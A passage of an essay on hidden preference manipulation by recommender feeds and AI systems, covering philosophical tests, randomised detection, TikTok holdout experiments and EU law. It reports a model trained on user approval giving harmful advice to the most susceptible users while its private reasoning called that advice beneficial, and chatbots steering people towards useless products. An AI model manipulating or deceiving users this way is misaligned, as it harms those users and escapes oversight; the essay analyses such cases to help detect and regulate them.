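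In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described a change of preference that may need no outside power. He discussed the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought people often adjust their wants to their options in this way without realising it. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what one can have, and from changing one's mind after trying the alternatives. Vasanti, who came to see her husband's abuse as a normal part of a woman's life, may have adapted to a situation she saw no way to leave.

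We can test for sour grapes by restoring the missing option and seeing whether the preference reverses. If the fox finds a ladder and then likes grapes, he disliked them only because he couldn't reach them. But Ines did not talk herself out of liking crafts. She is as likely as ever to click on a craft video, and she came to like outrage by watching it. Elster's account therefore gives us no reason to fault the feed. It would apply to a different viewer, who decided that crafts were boring after the feed stopped showing them.

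### What a feed can reveal

Brown thinks authenticity has at least two parts: acting on the desires one reflectively endorses, and understanding oneself. He thinks feeds damage the first but sometimes help with the second, which is a reason to doubt that the best feed would leave people's wants alone unless they asked it to change them.

Learning from clicks does damage because the system will often serve desires that people wish they didn't have. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that offered people hard-to-override limits on their phone use. 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits into the final weeks, even though they had no incentive to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

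Yet a feed can also help people learn something about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but Brown stresses that she reached the conclusion herself rather than accepting it from the software.

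Other users may get the question wrong. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, sees less of her relatives and tries harder to be progressive. But the system chose the posts because of her London neighbourhood. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed the posts would not have helped, because she needed to know how those users were like her.

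House's story complicates approval beforehand. She could hardly have asked in advance for a discovery she did not know she could make, and a feed that showed her only what she requested would probably never have offered the playlist. Brown's answer is to design controls that reveal how the system has classified a person, for example by telling her which group's posts she often reads and asking whether she wants more.

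His account is less useful for Ines. If she has come to want her taste for outrage, the feed no longer frustrates her second-order desires, and a true explanation of why it shows her outrage would be that she likes it. She would also need to know that she had not always liked it and that the feed had helped cause the change.

### Clicks as evidence of welfare

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that a familiar justification for recommenders has no coherent theory behind it. The justification is that recommenders estimate what people prefer and give it to them, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. A company might use it to argue that these worries are overdone. But research on recommenders has not worked out how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and it relies on economic ideas that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has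 undermined.

The justification assumes that Ines's 7.5 clicks express a preference she would stand by, and that satisfying this preference would make her life better. Either assumption may be wrong, since the feed helped to create the preference. The feed's prediction that she would like outrage also came true partly because the feed acted on it.

If Ines stops clicking on crafts, the recommender data is still evidence that something has changed, and a researcher can investigate. But a company cannot use her clicks to show that the change was good for her, so no one can run any of the tests on engagement data alone.

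### The blue shoes

AI safety researchers have tried to define manipulation in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to pass on a false warning of American missiles. In the post's example, he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. A robot butler who knew this would still have to serve him something. The post suggests that the butler may know how breakfast affects Petrov's decision but should ignore this when choosing what to serve.

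An AI system that followed that rule would teach poorly. The essay on empowerment objects that a system can't explain a difficult new idea well unless it cares whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

One commenter on the Petrov post proposed a different test. Suppose you ask an AI system to help you buy shoes. If you would end up with blue shoes whatever preferences you started with, the system is probably manipulating you. A system that isn't manipulating you gives you information that helps you act on your own preferences, so people with different preferences end up with different shoes.

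The outrage feed fails this test for many starting points. If Ines's chance of clicking on outrage begins anywhere from 0.20 to 0.90, a system planning ten rounds ahead shows her only outrage and leaves her with a 0.90 chance of clicking on it. But if it begins at 0.10, ten outrage videos would earn only 5.4 clicks, fewer than the 6.0 from crafts, so the system shows her crafts. It would also show her crafts if her chance of clicking on them began at 0.80, because ten craft videos would then earn 8.0 clicks, more than the 7.5 from outrage. The verdict therefore depends on which starting preferences we try and how many.

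Another commenter objected that the shop might have only blue shoes in stock. An honest assistant would then send everyone home in blue. Good teaching can also produce a uniform result, since pupils who start with different ideas about the shape of the earth should finish with the same one. So a uniform result may come from the truth or from the available options.

More seriously, the test misses manipulation that adapts to its target. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing. Because people who started in different places ended up even further apart, the blue-shoes test would count the recommender as respecting their preferences. A personalised system is likely to work this way. The commenter offered the test as a useful way of thinking, not a watertight definition, and it does help to catch a system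 that pushes everyone towards the same product or opinion.

### When the target can detect nothing

The tests need different information, so they cope differently with influence that the target cannot discover:

| Test | Outrage feed | Weakest point | If Ines can detect nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Fails, if she would have refused | The system may change her second-order preferences first | Works if someone asks her before the influence begins |
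| Approval afterwards | Passes | The influence may have produced the approval | Doesn't work |
| Comparison with life without the system | Fails | Treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike | Works if outsiders can compare her with similar people |
| Approval of the full history (Christman) | Unclear | She judges with the values she now has | Works only if someone else finds the history and tells her |
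| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | Probably fails, if people the feed has not changed do the judging | Information may not remove an installed taste | Works with such people, if the relevant facts are public |
| Real interests (Lukes) | Fails only if she would choose differently once free of it | Someone has to decide when she is free enough | Works if outsiders can remove the influence and watch |
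| Limited options (Elster) | Passes | Misses tastes that grow through exposure | Works if outsiders can restore the options |
| Same result from any starting point | Fails for many starting points | Misses influence tailored to each person | Works if outsiders can try the system on many kinds of user |

Asking people whether they approve afterwards is the easiest test for a company to run, but it is the only one in the table that is useless here. Most of the others are still useful because their evidence comes from an earlier time or from other people.

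The most promising approach combines two of them. A comparison with similar people who did not have the feed can show that it changed what its users want, even if nobody noticed the change. The people who did not have the feed can then read about the change, take their time, and say whether they would want it for themselves. They might reject the outrage and accept the guitar lessons. They would misjudge some changes that people can appreciate only after going through them, such as becoming a parent or learning the piano, so their verdict should count as strong evidence but not as a veto.

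The combination still needs somebody whom the influence has not reached. Nobody inside a perfect simulation qualifies, because the operator can rewrite the comparison group along with everyone else. A less complete version of this problem could arise in an ordinary society. The essay on empowerment raises the concern that AI systems could follow social norms while gradually shifting them, so that a society ends up approving of things it would once have rejected. If nearly everyone had grown up with the same feeds, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group and could only consult what earlier generations had written about what they wanted.

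## Finding manipulation from outside and regulating it

Researchers with a comparison group can detect influence that none of the people affected could have noticed. One person's opinions change for many reasons, which makes a small effect from a feed hard to see. Across thousands of people, the changes that have other causes mostly cancel out, and the feed's effect remains.

### A shift of two points

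Suppose a feed raises its users' support for some policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. A person's answers also vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 10 points, because of her mood, the news or how she reads the question. Ines answers the survey before she joins and again a year later. Both answers vary in this way, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The feed's effect is about a seventh of that, which is too small for her to detect by comparing her two answers.

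Now suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to the feed and 2,000 to go without it, and compare the two averages at the end. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is

> √(10²/2,000 + 10²/2,000) ≈ 0.32 points

The shift is more than six times the standard error, so chance would almost never produce it. This assumes that everyone has the same underlying opinion. If underlying opinions also differed with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would rise to about 0.71, and the shift would still be nearly three times as large. Surveying everyone beforehand and comparing the changes would lower the standard error to 0.45, because each person's stable opinion cancels out.

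The comparison only works if one group actually goes without the feed. The researchers must also be able to alter what people see, which usually requires access to the platform, although Piccardi and colleagues managed with a browser extension. They also have to choose their measure before they see the results. If they tested 20 unrelated opinions and the feed affected none of them, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that was significant at the usual 5% level.

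An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If the feed moved 2% of its users by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, and a study of this size would probably miss it. The chatbot that gave bad advice only to the most susceptible 2% of simulated users could go undetected for the same reason, unless researchers knew in advance which users to analyze separately.

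Detecting small effects requires very large studies. Researchers need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point shift, but about 40,000 per group for a shift of 0.2 points. A large platform can easily find that many users, but a university usually can't.

### Where the evidence comes from

Platforms already run comparisons like this. When engineers change a feed, they often withhold the change from a random group of users, called a holdout group, to measure its effect. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that in early 2022 TikTok withheld a protection against repetitive distressing videos from a holdout group of about 10% of its American users, an estimated 15 million people. One was a 16-year-old who died by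 suicide after the app repeatedly showed him videos about self-harm and depression. An internal review linked what he saw to the decision to withhold the protection.

The complaint also describes three experiments from 2023 on Algo Refresh, a button meant to reset a user's recommendations. In more than 63,000 cases, TikTok allegedly gave people a button that did nothing, and they believed it had worked. The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* reports that TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests its features.

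If the allegations are true, the company had a comparison group large enough to detect very small changes in almost anything about its users. It allegedly looked at engagement, time on the app and advertising revenue. A company learns from a holdout group only what it chooses to measure, and the public learned about these groups years later, through court proceedings. The people in them had not agreed to take part, which is a serious objection when a company is withholding a protection from them.

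Outsiders can audit a feed without the company's help. They can set up dummy accounts, make some of them linger on sad videos, and record what the feed offers next. This shows how the system responds to a certain kind of behaviour, but not whether it changes anyone's preferences, because a dummy account has none. In data donation, real users request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. The records can show that a user saw more and more outrage over a year, but not what she would have wanted if she hadn't seen it. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't.

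Internal documents can show what a company knew and intended, which experiments on users cannot. In one document quoted in the New York complaint, a product manager objects that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. But such documents usually emerge through leaks and lawsuits, so the available pages are those that somebody wanted the public to see. They also can't show effects that the company never looked for.

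All these methods work less well when an influence reaches everyone. People in a holdout group are still influenced by friends and journalists who use the feed. If the feed moves its users by 2 points and their influence moves the holdout group by 1.5, the experiment will find a difference of only half a point. A technology is easier to study while it is still spreading. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier and later in the 2000s, and concluded that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Nobody could repeat that study on today's students, because every college now has social media.

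### Telling people about the influence

Once someone finds an influence, the easiest remedy is to make the company disclose it. Experiments on announced nudges suggest that this would do little to protect people. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical living will in which one kind of care was already selected. Telling them about this default did little to weaken its effect. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) got similar results with consumer choices, and suggested that this is because people who learn about a default often don't know how to correct for it. Asking people to spell out their own preferences did more to reduce the default's effect.

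These results agree with the pooled experiments on nudges and with the failure of warnings about slanted writing assistants. The more promising remedy, asking people to put their preferences into words, would not help Ines, because in the tenth round she would describe her taste for outrage.

Disclosure has other uses. Steffel and colleagues found that people considered disclosed defaults more ethical than hidden ones, even though both worked equally well. People who know about an influence can also complain or switch services. But a notice that "we personalise your feed" would fail Bovens's test, because users would learn what kind of influence is used but not how to recognise it at work. A company could instead publish the results of its holdout experiments, much as a medicine leaflet lists side effects that no patient could have worked out alone.

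### What developers promise

Some AI developers have written rules about influence for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's model Claude, says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

The test doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice, and it suits chatbots with hidden instructions, such as the ones that steered people towards useless products. It is weaker when there is no hidden aim. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users, its private reasoning nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. A model that reasoned this way would not be reluctant to disclose anything, and neither would the manager of Anna's cafeteria, who would gladly explain why the salad is at the front.

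The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 version told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The October 2026 version makes human agency one of five values and faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under it, models should serve what people value and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that.

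This is a good rule for an assistant whose user already has settled aims. It protects a user less if the assistant has gradually changed her aims, because her instructions will reflect the new ones. A ban on agendas has a similar gap, since the feed that changed Ines was optimizing only for a high score. Protecting human agency could fill the gap if agency includes how people form their aims as well as whether they can pursue them.

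Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. This helps when a user can see the behaviour in a conversation. Testing whether a year of conversations changes what people want requires a randomised comparison, whatever rules the company publishes.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* gives the full wording, which has four elements. Nobody may put on the market, put into service or use an AI system if:

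1. it deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. the objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. this causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
4. it does so in a manner that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

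The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the Commission published its interpretation, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

On the Commission's reading, the word "purposefully" in the first element doesn't require that any human intended to deceive, as long as the system deploys the techniques (DLA Piper, 2025). A chatbot that learned by trial and error to flatter or mislead people could therefore fall under the ban.

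The second element is wider than the Commission first proposed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament's amendments extended it to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and groups as well as individuals. The final text also covers unintended distortion. Recital 29 gives companies some protection, since it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the AI system and beyond the company's control.

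For the third element, the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). This matters for hidden influence because a regulator could establish such a link with a randomised comparison, without finding any user who had noticed the influence.

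The fourth element, significant harm, exempts the most systems from the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm. They include a companion chatbot designed to make people more engaged, provided it uses no manipulative or deceptive practices, and a system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking. By the same reasoning, the article would allow an AI system to splice images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, a practice that Thaler, Sunstein and Bovens all found unacceptable. Other law may still apply. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that a separate directive bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications.

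The outrage feed would probably be lawful under this article. It distorts behaviour, and an experiment could show this. But Ines knows what is in the videos and chooses them because she likes them, so it is hard to argue that anyone has impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She is also content, which makes significant harm hard to prove, even though Recital 29 counts harms that accumulate over time.

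In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act. They wanted the law to draw on research into preference change, and to count lost time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion as harms. Later amendments addressed their complaint that the draft relied too much on subliminal techniques. However, the Act's article on manipulation is still about decisions, so its wording is a bad fit for a system that first changes what someone wants and then helps her make well-informed decisions about getting it.

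### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates feeds more directly. Online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options for changing them, in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things about a person). They must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks.

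Ines might learn from a list of parameters that her feed uses viewing time, but not what a year of using such a feed does to people. Users can switch to the unprofiled feed, but someone who likes how the profiled feed has changed her has no reason to do so. In the experiments on Meta's platforms and X, turning the algorithm off did not detectably change users' politics. Research access is the most useful of these rules for finding hidden influence. Its main limitation is that researchers cannot require a platform to run a new experiment. They can only request data it already has, which may include the results of its own tests.

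The Commission has begun to enforce the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, DW reports. In February 2026, in a case about "addictive design", it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

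The case closest to Ines's came on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects to the recommender itself, which shows people more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more they interact with them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to requests to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed.

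The Commission suggests that TikTok could rely more on people's explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. An official acknowledged that the Commission was targeting a business model based on engagement, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok can still respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

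These changes would help people whose feeds conflict with their stated wishes, but they would do less for someone whose wishes have changed along with her feed, because she would never press the button. The Commission's case also rests on damage to mental health, such as anxiety and worsening eating disorders. This argument is easier to defend than a complaint about altered tastes, but it doesn't cover users whose tastes have changed and who feel fine.

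### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main rules on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. This would close a gap in the DSA, which already has a similar rule. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the DSA's rule applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that consumer and data protection law cover.

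Consumer law usually protects people's decisions about what to buy, and Ines buys nothing from her feed. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A feed that manipulated people into continuing to scroll could then break the law without selling them anything. Courts would still have to decide whether choosing Ines's videos is part of running an interface, and whether gradually changing her tastes is manipulation.

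The proposal also addresses addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) finds that the term appears in the operative text of EU legislation for the first time in this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal. Companies would have to let people turn off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider an off switch too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt objects that it makes users responsible even though the apps undermine their ability to choose. Her Social Democratic group wants feeds to be non-personalised by default and addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly consents.

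The critics have the better argument when tastes can change. If the features start switched on, Ines finds the switch after weeks of outrage, when she no longer wants to use it. The company has to ask her while she still prefers crafts if the features are off by default. But with that default, some people would miss recommendations that they didn't know to ask for and would have benefited from, as Ellie House did when her feeds led her to question her sexuality.

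In early December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure before becoming law, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Rights for people who noticed nothing

Regulators choose which companies to pursue, so some writers would also give individuals their own right against manipulation. Cass Sunstein argued in *Manipulation as Theft* (2021) that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about a legal right, because manipulation is hard to define and a general ban might prohibit far too much. He would begin by banning particular practices, on the principle that some manipulators are thieves who use trickery instead of force.

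The comparison with theft works well for a free trial that quietly becomes a subscription, because the customer can point to the missing money. It is less clear what the feed has taken from Ines. Perhaps it took her evenings, but she would say she enjoyed them.

In a 2021 chapter, Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg discuss a legal right to mental integrity, a right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. This right doesn't depend on loss. They give three reasons for having it. First, some cases seem wrong simply because someone has interfered with another person's mind. Second, the law already protects the body in this way, so it would be inconsistent not to protect the mind. Third, new technology has made the protection more necessary.

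Such a right would cover contented victims, much as a homeowner has a claim against Ripstein's harmless intruder. Beth would have a claim against her brainwashers however much she loves philosophy. But a court would still have to decide which influences count as interference. Douglas himself made that harder by arguing in 2022 that if nudges treat people as rational agents, stimulating their brains without consent can too. It may therefore be difficult to ban such stimulation and permit nudges just by asking whether each respects people's reason.

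Even a well-defined right is of little use to someone who doesn't know it has been violated. Suppose Ines does find out, from a published experiment. Of 2,000 people with the feed, 500 ended up preferring outrage, compared with 400 of the 2,000 without it. If the feed put nobody off outrage, it changed 100 people. But nobody can tell those 100 from the 400 who would have come to like outrage anyway, so the probability that the feed changed any given person among the 500 is only 20%. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so all 500 would lose, including the 100 the feed did change.

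Courts face the same problem with chemicals that raise the rate of a common disease. An individual can win on statistics alone only if the exposure at least doubles the rate, which here would mean 800 people instead of 500. Few of the measured effects of feeds and chatbots are close to that large.

Claims on behalf of everyone avoid the difficulty, because no one has to identify the 100. New York sued TikTok this way, which no user whose reset button didn't work could have done alone. Alabama brought another such case, which TikTok settled in September 2026 by agreeing to pay between $100 million and $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers.

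A legislature could go further and shift the burden of proof to the company. It might require a very large platform to keep a group of willing users on an unpersonalised feed, let outsiders measure what they and other users come to want, and take responsibility for any difference it cannot explain. The company would then pay to find influence that its users cannot see. However, the volunteers would have to stay on that feed for years, and people on the personalised feed could still influence them.
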